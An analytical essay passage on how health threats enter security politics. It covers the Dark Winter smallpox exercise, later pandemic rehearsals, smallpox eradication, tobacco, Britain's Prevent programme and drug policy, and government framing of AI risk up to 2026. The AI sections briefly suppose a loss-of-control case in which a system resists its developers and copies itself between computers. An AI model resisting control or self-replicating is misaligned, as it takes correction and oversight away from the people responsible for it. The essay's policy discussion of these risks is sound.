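| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

If each case infects ten people instead of two, there are five times as many new cases after one round of transmission and 125 times as many (5 × 5 × 5) after three.

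According to Lakoff's *Unprepared*, the designers of Dark Winter took their smallpox transmission rate of 10 from Yugoslavia's 1972 outbreak. They had studied 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and chose this rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, although it was not the most likely rate. The Yugoslav outbreak ended after 175 cases because the government quarantined contacts and vaccinated most of the population. Barrett, in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, adds that it mainly struck marginalized Kosovan Albanians, and that the designers left out the social conditions in which it had spread.

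Many epidemiologists thought 10 infections per patient was too high. J. Michael Lane, who had directed smallpox eradication at the CDC, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, partly because most were too ill to leave their beds by the time they were infectious. A later review of 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America, *Transmission patterns of smallpox*, supports his view. The first patients infected a median of two people, and most outbreaks had fewer than five cases. But the number infected by the first patients ranged from zero to 38. In 1970, a patient in a German hospital infected 19 others, including a visitor who had only stepped into the lobby. CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reports a middle estimate of four to six, rising to 10 or more in hospitals and crowded,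 poor populations.

The designers had some reason to be cautious, because nobody knows how fast smallpox would spread in a modern city, where many buildings recirculate their air, as *What was the primary mode of smallpox transmission?* points out. A rate of 10 infections per patient is possible but extreme, and planners should have seen it beside lower ones. The choice matters because a rate of three would have left hospitals with far fewer patients. Larsen later dismissed the criticism in Recoil Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter*, saying the rate was irrelevant to whether the country was prepared, though he remembered it as three.

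The vaccine ran out mainly because of another assumption, about how politicians would distribute it. The players had decided to vaccinate mainly patients' contacts and essential workers, but at the second meeting they learned that political pressure had since sent nine million doses to 15 states. The armed forces had taken another 1.75 million. The designers estimated 100 contacts per patient, so the 2,000 patients at that point had about 200,000 contacts. Even 16,000 patients would have had 1.6 million, well under the original 12 million doses, though tracing that many people in time would have been very difficult. Lakoff concludes that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster.

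### What the exercise changed

Several players testified to Congress in July 2001, and members watched a video of the imagined epidemic. The committee chairman said he felt as if he were "in the middle of a movie". Larsen said the White House asked for a briefing about nine days after September 11. According to Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*, Larsen made his rounds, including a meeting with Vice President Dick Cheney, carrying a vial of powder fine enough to reach the lungs, and no security officer asked him about it. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to Dark Winter several times.

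The order of events helps to separate the effects of the exercise from those of the attacks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The CDC orders 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter |
| September–October 2001 | The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters |
| November 2001 | The government raises its order to 209 million doses |
| December 2002 | President Bush announces a smallpox vaccination campaign |
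| July 2004 | Bush signs the Project BioShield Act |

The government placed its first order for smallpox vaccine before Dark Winter and did not enlarge it in the eleven weeks between the exercise and September 11. According to a paper in a Munk School collection, real crises such as the anthrax letters influenced preparedness more than exercises did.

But the attacks do not explain why the government then bought so much smallpox vaccine, since the letters contained anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Biodefense experts had considered smallpox the main danger since at least 1999, and Dark Winter had given them a vivid way to present it to officials who were suddenly willing to listen. The attacks probably brought the money and urgency, while the experts, with the exercise as their best illustration, influenced much of what the government bought.

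Dark Winter had less influence on Project BioShield. The law set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to get companies to develop drugs and vaccines that had no ordinary market. The shortage in the exercise illustrated the need, but the first large contract, worth $877 million, was for an anthrax vaccine. The government canceled it in 2006 because the company could not deliver.

### The vaccination campaign of 2003

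Bush ordered smallpox vaccination for about 500,000 military personnel, and his administration asked a similar number of health workers to volunteer. Up to 10 million other health and emergency workers were to follow. The administration was then preparing to invade Iraq, which it suspected of having biological weapons.

The armed forces vaccinated about 450,000 people against smallpox in under six months. The civilian program reached about 39,000, less than a tenth of its initial target. In the Dark Winter scenario, crowds had fought for the vaccine, but in 2003 there was no smallpox, and many hospitals and nurses refused to take part. At first, people injured by the vaccine had no dedicated compensation.

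The smallpox vaccine contains a live, related virus, and doctors knew it occasionally caused severe reactions. They did not expect heart inflammation, which developed in 21 civilian volunteers and 37 military personnel during the first months of vaccination. Two health workers also died of heart attacks in March 2003. Investigators could not establish that the vaccine had caused these deaths, but the CDC told people with heart disease not to take it, and volunteering nearly stopped.

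Supporters could fairly say that even a few thousand vaccinated health workers could have protected the rest after an attack. Lane had recommended a core group of about 40,000, almost exactly the number the program reached. However, the administration had planned a much larger program and failed to carry it out.

### Three rehearsals before COVID-19

| Exercise | Organizer | Imagined outbreak | Imagined deaths |
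|---|---|---|---|
| Clade X, May 2018 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | An engineered virus that extremists release | 150 million worldwide in 20 months |
| Crimson Contagion, January–August 2019 | US Department of Health and Human Services | Influenza that travelers bring from China | 586,000 in the United States |
| Event 201, October 2019 | Johns Hopkins, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation | A coronavirus from Brazilian pig farms | 65 million worldwide in 18 months |

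In Clade X, former officials argued over travel bans and over who should receive scarce vaccine first, as real governments did two years later. Its organizers recommended learning to make vaccines for unfamiliar diseases within months. Few officials in Washington acted on their advice. The head of the White House's global health security team had left about a week before the exercise, and the White House soon dissolved the team as a separate unit.

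Crimson Contagion was the most useful of the three because serving officials from 12 states and many federal agencies took part. They found that the country could not make enough masks, that agencies disagreed about who was in charge, and that states did not know how to request supplies. The same problems recurred in 2020, and COVID-19 deaths passed the exercise's imagined toll in the spring of 2021. The exercise simulated influenza, for which laboratories already had tests and companies had vaccine factories, so officials got little practice for the failure of the CDC's first coronavirus test. A draft report circulated in October 2019, about three months before the first American case. The White House later cited an executive order on influenza vaccines as evidence that it had prepared, but the order did nothing about masks.

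In Event 201, fifteen players from business, government and public health discussed medical supplies, trade, finance and communication. They foresaw false rumors, canceled flights and a deep recession, and their assumption that there would be no vaccine in the first year was nearly correct. They overestimated deaths, which WHO puts at about 15 million by the end of 2021, and gave far more attention to keeping trade and travel going than to stay-at-home orders. The organizers published their recommendations on January 17, 2020, too late for anyone to carry them out.

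A more general failure was misjudging which countries would cope. Days after Event 201, the same Johns Hopkins center and its partners published an index that ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries. Both had some of the highest death rates among rich countries in 2020.

### Event 201 in conspiracy theories

When a real coronavirus spread in January 2020, people on social media claimed that the organizers of Event 201 had predicted or planned it. They suspected the Gates Foundation because it funds vaccines, and the head of China's disease control agency because he had been one of the players. Many people also read the exercise's 65 million imagined deaths as a forecast.

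The Johns Hopkins center replied on January 24 that it had made no prediction, had said so during the exercise, and had given its fictional virus different characteristics. The reply did little to stop the theories, which soon spread to older exercises. *The 2001 Dark Winter Tabletop Exercise*, an online post, calls Dark Winter a rehearsal for Event 201 and for a COVID-19 "pseudo-pandemic". The post also reproduces the organizers' notice that the scenario was fictional.

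Event 201's resemblance to COVID-19 is less remarkable than it looks. SARS and MERS had already made coronaviruses an obvious choice, and institutes hold so many exercises that some will resemble later events. In March 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, ran an exercise in which an engineered strain of monkeypox caused an outbreak beginning in May 2022. A natural strain of mpox spread around the world that same month. Event 201's organizers also broadcast it live, which is hard to reconcile with a secret plot.

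The exercises did contain some of what critics objected to. In Dark Winter, players considered compulsory isolation and limits on speech, and the Event 201 recommendations asked governments and media companies to work together against misinformation. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. devoted a chapter of his 2021 book *The Real Anthony Fauci* to such exercises, which he presented as training for authoritarian responses to disease. In 2025 he became secretary of the Department of Health and Human Services, which had run Crimson Contagion. Organizers would have a better answer to such critics if their players also rehearsed the limits on emergency powers, for example by having a judge strike down a quarantine.

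### Imagination in place of statistics

Lakoff argues that planners have to imagine catastrophes they cannot quantify. A smallpox attack was one of these, since none had happened in modern times. By acting one out, officials turned an unknown threat into a list of problems they could work on, such as too few doses or unclear authority. *The generic biothreat, or, how we became unprepared* (Lakoff, 2008) describes a shift over three decades in which officials came to see infectious disease as something to prepare for as well as prevent.

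Lakoff also emphasizes the feelings that exercises produce. Dark Winter's designers wanted to persuade security officials who doubted the threat, and graphic images of dying patients did so better than memos had. *Crisis! How emergency preparedness logic changes global health policy* explains that repeated exercises sustain the sense of emergency that maintains attention and funding. Exercises are therefore useful to a securitizing actor, because a few dozen influential people experience the threat before anyone has shown how likely it is.

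Defenders of the exercises argue that they reveal gaps cheaply. Crimson Contagion cost very little compared with a pandemic, and it revealed the mask shortage months in advance. Officials who have met once in a conference room may also cooperate more easily in a crisis. Henderson, the epidemiologist who had led WHO's smallpox eradication program, admitted in 1999 that an attack was unlikely and based his case for preparing on how large the catastrophe would be.

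Both arguments are right, but they address different questions. An exercise can show that two agencies each believe they control the vaccine, which is worth fixing whatever the odds of an attack. It cannot show how likely an attack is, so it is no guide to whether 10 million people should accept a vaccine with known side effects. That decision requires estimates with margins of error. *Planning for smallpox outbreaks* (Ferguson, Keeling and colleagues, 2003) asks modelers to communicate such uncertainties accurately to policymakers. Dark Winter's organizers could have done so by running the last briefing twice, once with R at 10 and once with R at 3.

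### Exercises about AI

Since 2024, government agencies and research institutes have held similar exercises on AI. They differ mainly in whom the players regard as the opponent.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises in 2024, in which about 150 specialists from government, industry and allied countries worked through attacks involving AI systems. The second focused on attacks on financial companies. Both scenarios resembled today's cyberattacks, and all the players were on the same side, so the exercises rehearsed cooperation. In January 2025 the agency published a guide on what companies should voluntarily report and to whom.

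In *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, players run governments and AI companies that compete to develop ever more powerful systems. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 games over four years. Races between the players made the imagined world unstable, and good endings nearly always required rivals to coordinate. The finding is plausible, but the games cannot confirm that racing is dangerous, because the designers wrote rules that made it dangerous.

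The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, used about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of an AI race between the United States and China. In RAND's exercises, published the same year, players took the roles of senior American security officials. One scenario began with severe cyberattacks of unknown origin, and the players struggled to choose a response without knowing whether a hostile state, terrorists or an AI system outside human control was responsible. This is a reason to plan some measures, such as backup systems for hospitals, that work whatever the cause.

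The race scenarios depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, as much as Dark Winter depended on its assumption that each smallpox case would infect 10 other people. If AI makes research ten times faster, a year's progress takes about five weeks, and players have almost no time to negotiate. If it makes research only one and a half times faster, the same progress takes eight months, and an agreement looks possible. Smallpox modelers could consult dozens of past outbreaks, but designers of AI exercises have only a few years of evidence about research speed, so they should run each scenario at several speeds.

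Lakoff noticed that Dark Winter, unlike Cold War war games, had no team playing the enemy. AI race exercises again include one. This makes sense for studying competition, but a player who has to represent China may act out what Americans expect of it. At Event 201, the head of China's disease control agency sat at the same table as a former deputy director of the CIA, whereas in most AI exercises other people play the Chinese officials whose cooperation the players need.

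## Health campaigns that stayed out of security politics and some that did not

Soviet and American health officials worked together during the Cold War on the campaign that eradicated smallpox, despite having good reasons to avoid each other. They ran it mostly through ordinary meetings, budgets and vaccine shipments. After eradication, the remaining virus stocks became the subject of a security dispute between some of the same governments. Tobacco control, Britain's Prevent program and drug policy offer further contrasts.

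### Smallpox and the two superpowers

In May 1958, the Soviet Union sent a delegation to the World Health Assembly for the first time in ten years. Its leader, deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936, but travelers still brought in hundreds of cases a year. Manela argues in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that the proposal also had a political motive, because WHO was then concentrating on a malaria campaign that the United States funded and in which the Soviets had no role. The Americans responded coolly, and for several years WHO's smallpox program had one medical officer in Geneva, four field staff and at most $200,000 a year.

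The United States changed its position on smallpox eradication in 1965. The malaria campaign was failing, the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation, and President Johnson wanted an inexpensive example of international cooperation. Officials also justified such health programs to American audiences by arguing that disease and poverty were the "best breeding place for Communism". Smallpox eradication therefore had a security justification, as AIDS treatment would later, but the campaign still relied on vaccinators, needles and weekly reports.

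Many governments doubted that smallpox could be eradicated. Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, record that the World Health Assembly debated the ten-year plan for three days in 1966 and passed it with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Henderson, an American, then ran the program for WHO. The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion vaccine doses used, and the United States gave money and staff.

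CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, from the think tank that initiated Dark Winter, names three conditions that made this cooperation possible: WHO provided a forum, each superpower had its own interest in success, and politicians mostly left the experts alone. The United States had a financial interest. It spent about $32 million on the global campaign and recovered that in about two years, because protecting its own population had cost $15–20 million a year. Manela adds that it helped that WHO could take the credit, since neither superpower would have given it to the other. When some Soviet vaccine proved weak, Henderson settled the matter privately.

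Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, object to histories of smallpox eradication that begin with American support. WHO's members had made smallpox a priority in 1948, its regional body for the Americas voted for a campaign in 1950, and national programs had reduced the disease well before 1967. Their account gives the superpowers a smaller role, but it strengthens the impression that the campaign was built on routine diplomacy.

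The vaccine also made cooperation easier. It cost one or two cents a dose, the freeze-dried version survived tropical heat for a month, and one dose gave long protection. A vaccinator could learn to use the new forked needle in 15 minutes and vaccinate 500 people a day. Countries could give doses away without leaving their own citizens unprotected, which they feared would happen if they gave away COVID-19 vaccines in 2021.

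Campaigns that stayed out of security politics could still be coercive. In South Asia in the mid-1970s, some teams vaccinated people by force. One team in India broke into the house of a tribal leader at night and held down the man, who believed his religion required him to resist. Manela calls physical force atypical, but a program that aims for zero cases cannot easily accept a refusal.

The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

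### The virus in two laboratories

Seventy-five laboratories held the smallpox virus in 1975, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. In 1978, an infection linked to a laboratory killed a medical photographer in Birmingham, England. By 1984, only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, still had official stocks.

Not Even Past, a history website, recounts that in 1992 a senior official from the Soviet biological weapons program revealed that the country had developed a highly lethal strain of smallpox as a weapon and secretly stored a large amount of it. The Soviet Union had also been the smallpox eradication campaign's largest donor of vaccine. Two decades of friendly work between health officials had not exposed the weapons program. Sandakhchiev, who directed the Siberian laboratory that now keeps Russia's stock of the virus, recalls in *We'd Better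 Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each superpower suspected the other of using smallpox research for weapons even while they cooperated.

In 1996, WHO's member states decided that Russia and the United States should destroy their smallpox virus stocks in June 1999, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. Neither country did, and the World Health Assembly has since allowed them to keep the virus temporarily for research. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* traces the Assembly's resolutions up to 2011, when it postponed the question again. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists visits to the Russian laboratory in November 2025 and the American one in spring 2026.

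People who want the smallpox virus destroyed make a security argument as well as a safety one. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* argues that hostile states could cite the American and Russian stocks to justify arsenals of their own, and that after destruction everyone would know any new case was deliberate. The second claim is too strong, because an accident with a forgotten sample would still be possible. In 2014, workers found vials of live virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington.

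Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, argues for keeping the virus because it could teach researchers about the human immune system and because laboratories could now recreate it anyway. But if they can, destroying the stocks would hinder research less than he suggests and give less protection than supporters of destruction hope.

Success against smallpox had helped create the security problem. Countries had stopped vaccinating, so fewer people were immune each year, and an attacker could now exploit that. The virus itself had not become more dangerous since the 1960s.

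### Tobacco and manufactured doubt

Cigarettes usually kill after decades of use, and the companies that sell them are easy to identify. After researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that they decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. A tobacco executive summed up the approach as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

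The strategy worked for a long time. Smokers who sued almost always lost, partly because juries thought the smokers had known the risk. In 1994, American states began suing to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers, and leaked documents showed that companies had known much more than they admitted. In 1998, the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to open their files. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public.

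WHO's member states adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and more than 180 have joined it. It commits them to restrict advertising, put large warnings on packets, protect people from smoke in public places and keep the industry's interests out of health policy. The United States signed but never ratified it. Even so, the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023.

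Governments used taxes, lawsuits and labels against tobacco companies, which were wealthy and had knowingly sold a deadly product. The companies were also legal businesses that paid taxes and employed voters, and nobody feared a sudden catastrophe. Police became more involved only where the trade was illegal. A 2012 addition to the WHO tobacco treaty relies on customs officers and criminal law to stop cigarette smuggling.

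Ordinary politics was also slow. The treaty came more than half a century after the first strong evidence of harm, and tobacco still kills over 7 million people a year. A supporter of securitization could reasonably ask whether more alarm would have saved lives, because the companies' best defense was to prolong a normal debate, which is harder to do in an emergency.

### Prevent in the clinic

Prevent is the part of Britain's counterterrorism strategy aimed at stopping people from becoming terrorists. Since 2015, the law has required hospitals, schools, councils and prisons to have "due regard" to this aim. Health workers learn to notice signs of radicalization and refer patients who worry them, although the law does not require them to refer any particular patient. Police screen the referrals, and a local panel then offers some people voluntary support, such as mentoring or mental health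 care.

Officials describe Prevent as *safeguarding*, the term British health workers use for protecting children and vulnerable adults from abuse. Although this is the language of care, the Home Office, the interior ministry, is in charge. Patients heard no dramatic declaration, and most of the work consists of training sessions and forms. Prevent is therefore closer to Didier Bigo's account of security as administrative routine than to the Copenhagen School's account of security as something declared in speech.

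In the year to March 2025, people made 8,778 referrals to Prevent in England and Wales, and about one in six led to support from a panel. Most came from schools and the police. Medact, a charity of health workers that campaigns against Prevent, reported in 2020 that the health service trusts it studied had referred Muslims at about eight times the rate of other people. That figure covers only some trusts and doesn't show how many referrals were mistaken. Even so, patients who have heard it may well tell their doctors less. In 2016, the Royal College of Psychiatrists asked the government to publish the evidence behind its risk assessment method, because the college's members could not judge it.

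Prevent's defenders say that missed warnings can be deadly. Before a teenager murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, teachers had referred him to Prevent three times, and officials had closed the case each time. An official review found that they had closed it too early, partly because he had no clear ideology.

William Shawcross, who reviewed the whole program for the government in 2023, had a different objection. He thought staff were sending people who posed no terrorist risk into a counterterrorism program because they needed mental health care that was hard to get elsewhere.

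### Drugs between the clinic and the police

The main international drug treaty, the Single Convention of 1961, opens with concern for "the health and welfare of mankind" and then requires governments to punish the drug trade. Health language has accompanied criminal enforcement ever since. Security language can also accompany health spending. In 1971, President Nixon called drug abuse "public enemy number one", yet for a few years his administration spent more on treatment and prevention than on enforcement.

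Scotland offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. In the early 1980s, police pressure made clean needles hard to get in Edinburgh, and people who injected heroin shared needles. By 1986, about half of the injecting patients tested at one Edinburgh medical practice had HIV, compared with about one in 20 people who injected drugs sampled in Glasgow. The cities differed in other ways, and the samples were small. The government's advisers nevertheless concluded in 1988 that HIV was a greater danger than drug use. Margaret Thatcher's government had already begun supporting needle exchanges, and HIV has remained rare among people who inject drugs in Britain.

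Portugal went further in 2001, when it decriminalized possession of small amounts of any drug. Selling drugs remained a crime. Police now send users to panels overseen by the health ministry, which can recommend treatment or impose a fine. New HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs fell by more than 90 percent over roughly the next 15 years, though Portugal was also expanding treatment, which probably explains much of the decline.

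The United States, by contrast, has recently treated drugs more as a security threat. Overdose deaths fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, as treatment and the overdose antidote naloxone became easier to get, although researchers disagree about the main cause. In 2025, the Trump administration designated several drug cartels as terrorist organizations. From September, the military attacked boats that it said were carrying drugs, killing more than 100 people by the end of the year. In December, the president declared fentanyl, the opioid behind most of the deaths, a weapon of mass destruction.

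Trump justified the attacks by claiming that each destroyed boat saved 25,000 American lives. At that rate, destroying four boats would save more people than die of overdoses in the country in a year. Fentanyl also enters the country mainly over land from Mexico. Because the emergency measures came after deaths had fallen and targeted a different route, the politics of confronting an enemy explain them better than the size of the health problem does.

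### A hypothesis about the conditions

The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Speed of harm | Who causes it | Who holds the remedy | Is the remedy scarce? | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox campaign | Steady where the disease was common | Nobody on purpose | WHO and donors of vaccine | No | Health officials |
| Smallpox virus stocks | Fast after a release | A possible attacker | Governments with vaccine | In many countries | Health and defense officials |
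| Tobacco | Decades | Legal companies | Legislatures and courts | No | Health ministries |
| Prevent | Sudden but rare attacks | Possible terrorists | Police, panels, clinics | Mental health care is | Interior ministry |
| Illegal drugs | Years, or minutes in an overdose | Traffickers | Clinics and police | Treatment often is | Usually justice or interior ministries |

In these cases, a health problem entered security politics when officials believed someone hostile was causing the harm and when police or defense officials had a large say. Suddenness alone does not distinguish these problems from the others, because security agencies are involved in Prevent and drug policy even in years without a sudden event.

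COVID-19 suggests that a disease can also become a security matter because it spreads quickly. The virus was not a weapon, but it spread faster than companies could make vaccine, and governments closed borders and kept supplies for themselves. Speed can matter with smallpox too. In 1972, while the eradication campaign was vaccinating people routinely elsewhere, Yugoslavia had an outbreak that Dark Winter's designers later used as a model. The authorities responded with roadblocks and a ban on public gatherings. They had plenty of vaccine within weeks, thanks partly to foreign donations, but very little time to contain the outbreak.

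One hypothesis is that a health problem tends to stay in ordinary politics if nobody thinks an enemy is behind it and officials have enough time and supplies to respond. Governments that suspect an enemy turn to police, soldiers and secrecy, while a shortage of time or supplies leads to hoarding and restrictions on movement. The AIDS resolution of 2000 fits, since the disease had no enemy behind it and spread slowly, and the measures stayed mild despite the security language. Brazil's response to Zika fits less well. There was no enemy and the disease seldom killed, yet the government sent soldiers into the streets from the start, perhaps because the Olympic Games were months away.

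The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. It comes from five cases whose outcomes were known in advance, too few to separate the effects of five conditions. An enemy and a security ministry usually appear together, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Portugal gives a small clue. Traffickers were still criminals after 2001, but the state treated users more mildly once the health ministry dealt with them. A government may therefore be able to divide a problem and keep part of it out of security politics, even while the enemy remains.

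### Where AI harms fall

AI harms differ from one another as much as smallpox differs from smoking:

| AI harm | Speed | Who causes it | Who holds the remedy | Is the remedy scarce? | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and mental health | Weeks to years | Legal companies | Developers, legislatures, courts | No | State governments and courts |
| AI-assisted attacks | Hours to weeks | Criminals or hostile states | Software companies, defenders, laboratories | Skilled defenders are | Often security agencies |
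| Loss of control | Unknown, possibly fast | Nobody on purpose, but the system may resist | Developers and cloud providers | Expertise probably is | Undecided |

Chatbots most resemble tobacco. Millions of people talk to *companion chatbots*, which imitate a friend, partner or therapist, and some of them disclose suicidal thoughts. In 2024, a Florida mother sued the company Character.AI after the death of her 14-year-old son, and in 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI after the death of their 16-year-old son. Other families have since sued. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. California's law, as Varma summarizes it in *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and periodically remind children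 that the chatbot is not human. Varma doubts that such a reminder can undo the emotional pull of a realistic companion, and he notes that companies can avoid some duties by not asking users' ages.

The evidence that chatbots cause harm is weaker than it was for cigarettes. Doll and Hill could compare smokers with nonsmokers, but suicide has many causes, and some people who confide in a chatbot may be safer for it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many of them the product harms or helps. OpenAI holds the records that researchers would need to find out, much as cigarette makers once kept their own research private.

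Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions, contrasts tobacco companies, which minimized the harm their products did, with AI executives, who say theirs could one day wipe out civilization. He thinks these warnings draw attention away from current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and suggest that only the makers can control the technology. His evidence is mostly circumstantial. Executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one themselves, and he raises the possibility of a secret agreement but thinks it unlikely. Scientists with little to gain have given the same warnings, and an executive's motives do not determine whether a danger is real.

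His own example suggests instead that companies dispute the harms people can sue them for and speak more freely about harms that have not happened. In a March 2026 trial over whether their platforms were addictive, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the products. OpenAI has likewise denied in court that ChatGPT caused the California boy's death, though its chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction. If this continues, the chatbot cases could take as long as the tobacco cases did, while the industry's own warnings push the rest of AI toward emergency politics.

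AI-assisted attacks meet both conditions for entering security politics, because someone intends the harm and an automated attack can spread before defenders have repaired their systems. In Britain, the public body that helps hospitals and companies with cyberattacks is part of an intelligence agency. Yet much of the prevention could happen under ordinary safety rules. For attacks with engineered viruses, Varma describes proposals to vet the users of biological AI models, keep dangerous data out of the training of openly available ones, and have a person check orders for synthetic DNA, all of which companies and laboratories could do under such rules. He still thinks the next pandemic is most likely to come from an animal.

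Loss of control of an AI system resembles a fast epidemic because early detection would matter a great deal and the system could copy itself between computers. As with smallpox, rival governments would share an interest in stopping it, since a system that escaped in one country could do damage in another. But cooperation would be harder than it was on smallpox, because the research and chips that make AI powerful also have military uses, while smallpox vaccine was of little use in a war.

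The choice of words may matter most for loss of control over AI, which can be seen as either an engineering failure or a struggle with an opponent. That choice could decide whether regulators or the armed forces take charge, and most governments have not settled which would lead.

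## How governments have framed AI risk since 2023

In October 2026, President Trump put the US intelligence chief in charge of a new AI task force, which settles who leads on AI there, at least for now. Three years earlier, the British government had briefly looked to public health for a model.

### Borrowings from health

In April 2023, Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, modeled on the Vaccine Taskforce, whose contracts had given the country early access to COVID-19 vaccines. Ministers borrowed from the emergency side of public health, copying the Vaccine Taskforce's structure of an outside expert in charge, its own money and a direct line to the prime minister. That November, the AI taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

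Other official texts mostly treat health as something that AI could damage. The EU's AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and its definition of the most serious risks from general-purpose models includes harm to public health. But its method comes from product safety law, which the EU also applies to toys and lifts. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military or national security purposes, which is partly how the EU has kept AI regulation out of security politics.

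The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI in a passage that also covers food, medicines and biosafety. The passage is in a chapter on national security, although grouping AI with these subjects resembles a public-health framing. Political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that Beijing presented AI as a security matter largely to win over local governments, companies and the public. He thought the resulting nationalism could harm China's own AI industry.

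### Threat and risk in American texts

The closest study of official language covers the United States. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Universidad de los Andes, Colombia, 2025), Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts from government bodies, scientific groups and experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. Following Corry's distinction, they looked for threat-based language, which names an opponent, and risk-based language, which calls for precaution.

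One study found both regulatory and militarized language in US government texts. Of the codes assigned to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, about 20 percent concerned regulation and under 2 percent militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, about 3 percent concerned regulation and 11 percent militarization, and the report mentioned China 696 times. Two texts used neither, including a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken at an event on AI and development.

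Scientific groups spoke more often of danger to humanity as a whole. Scholars use the term *macrosecuritization* for presenting an issue as an existential threat to a group larger than a nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the 2023 statement on extinction as threat-based because it names an existential threat and compares AI with nuclear war. That classification is debatable because the statement can also be read more mildly.

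The two kinds of language overlap in these counts. The code "risk" appears about three times as often as "threat". "Risk" occurs with "regulation" in about six of every hundred uses and "threat" in about two, which supports the distinction between them. But both occur with "militarization" in two or three of every hundred uses, so an official who speaks of risk may still have the armed forces in mind.

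Long reports contribute far more of the study's codes than short statements do, and the texts it covers end in 2024, before Trump's second term. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspect that threat language was more common under the first Trump administration than under Biden, but call the evidence inconclusive. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study. None of the codes they report concerns health, but they drew their first list of codes from securitization theory, so they would probably have missed health language anyway.

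The language governments use is also an incomplete guide to their measures. The Biden administration, for example, combined cautious, regulatory language with a wartime law and some secrecy. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on training and testing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this as ordinary politics, because drug and aircraft makers face similar duties. Yet Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that had been used to put American vaccine orders first. A year later, he signed a national security memorandum on AI with a classified annex.

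### Who leads, and what follows

| Decision | Who leads | What is secret | Exceptional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Science and technology department | Some test results | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Diplomats from Estonia and El Salvador | Little | None |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Foreign ministries | Little | None |
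| White House accord, September 2026 | The president and AI companies | Companies' internal controls | None; the accord is voluntary |
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | The US Treasury, at least in public | Details of the alert channel | None announced |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | US Director of National Intelligence | Not yet clear | None yet; its report is due in early 2027 |

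None of these decisions is a successful securitization by the Copenhagen School's definition, because no government has set ordinary rules aside. The choice of who leads may have more lasting effects, as Bigo's work on administrative routine would suggest.

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, it stayed in the same department. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, a meeting of defense and foreign policy officials, and said the institute's work would stay the same. But the government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, with a new team shared with the Home Office, the ministry that runs Prevent. This narrower list of harms left out discrimination, which worries Wagner, Doerr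 and Schmit most.

### Geneva and New York

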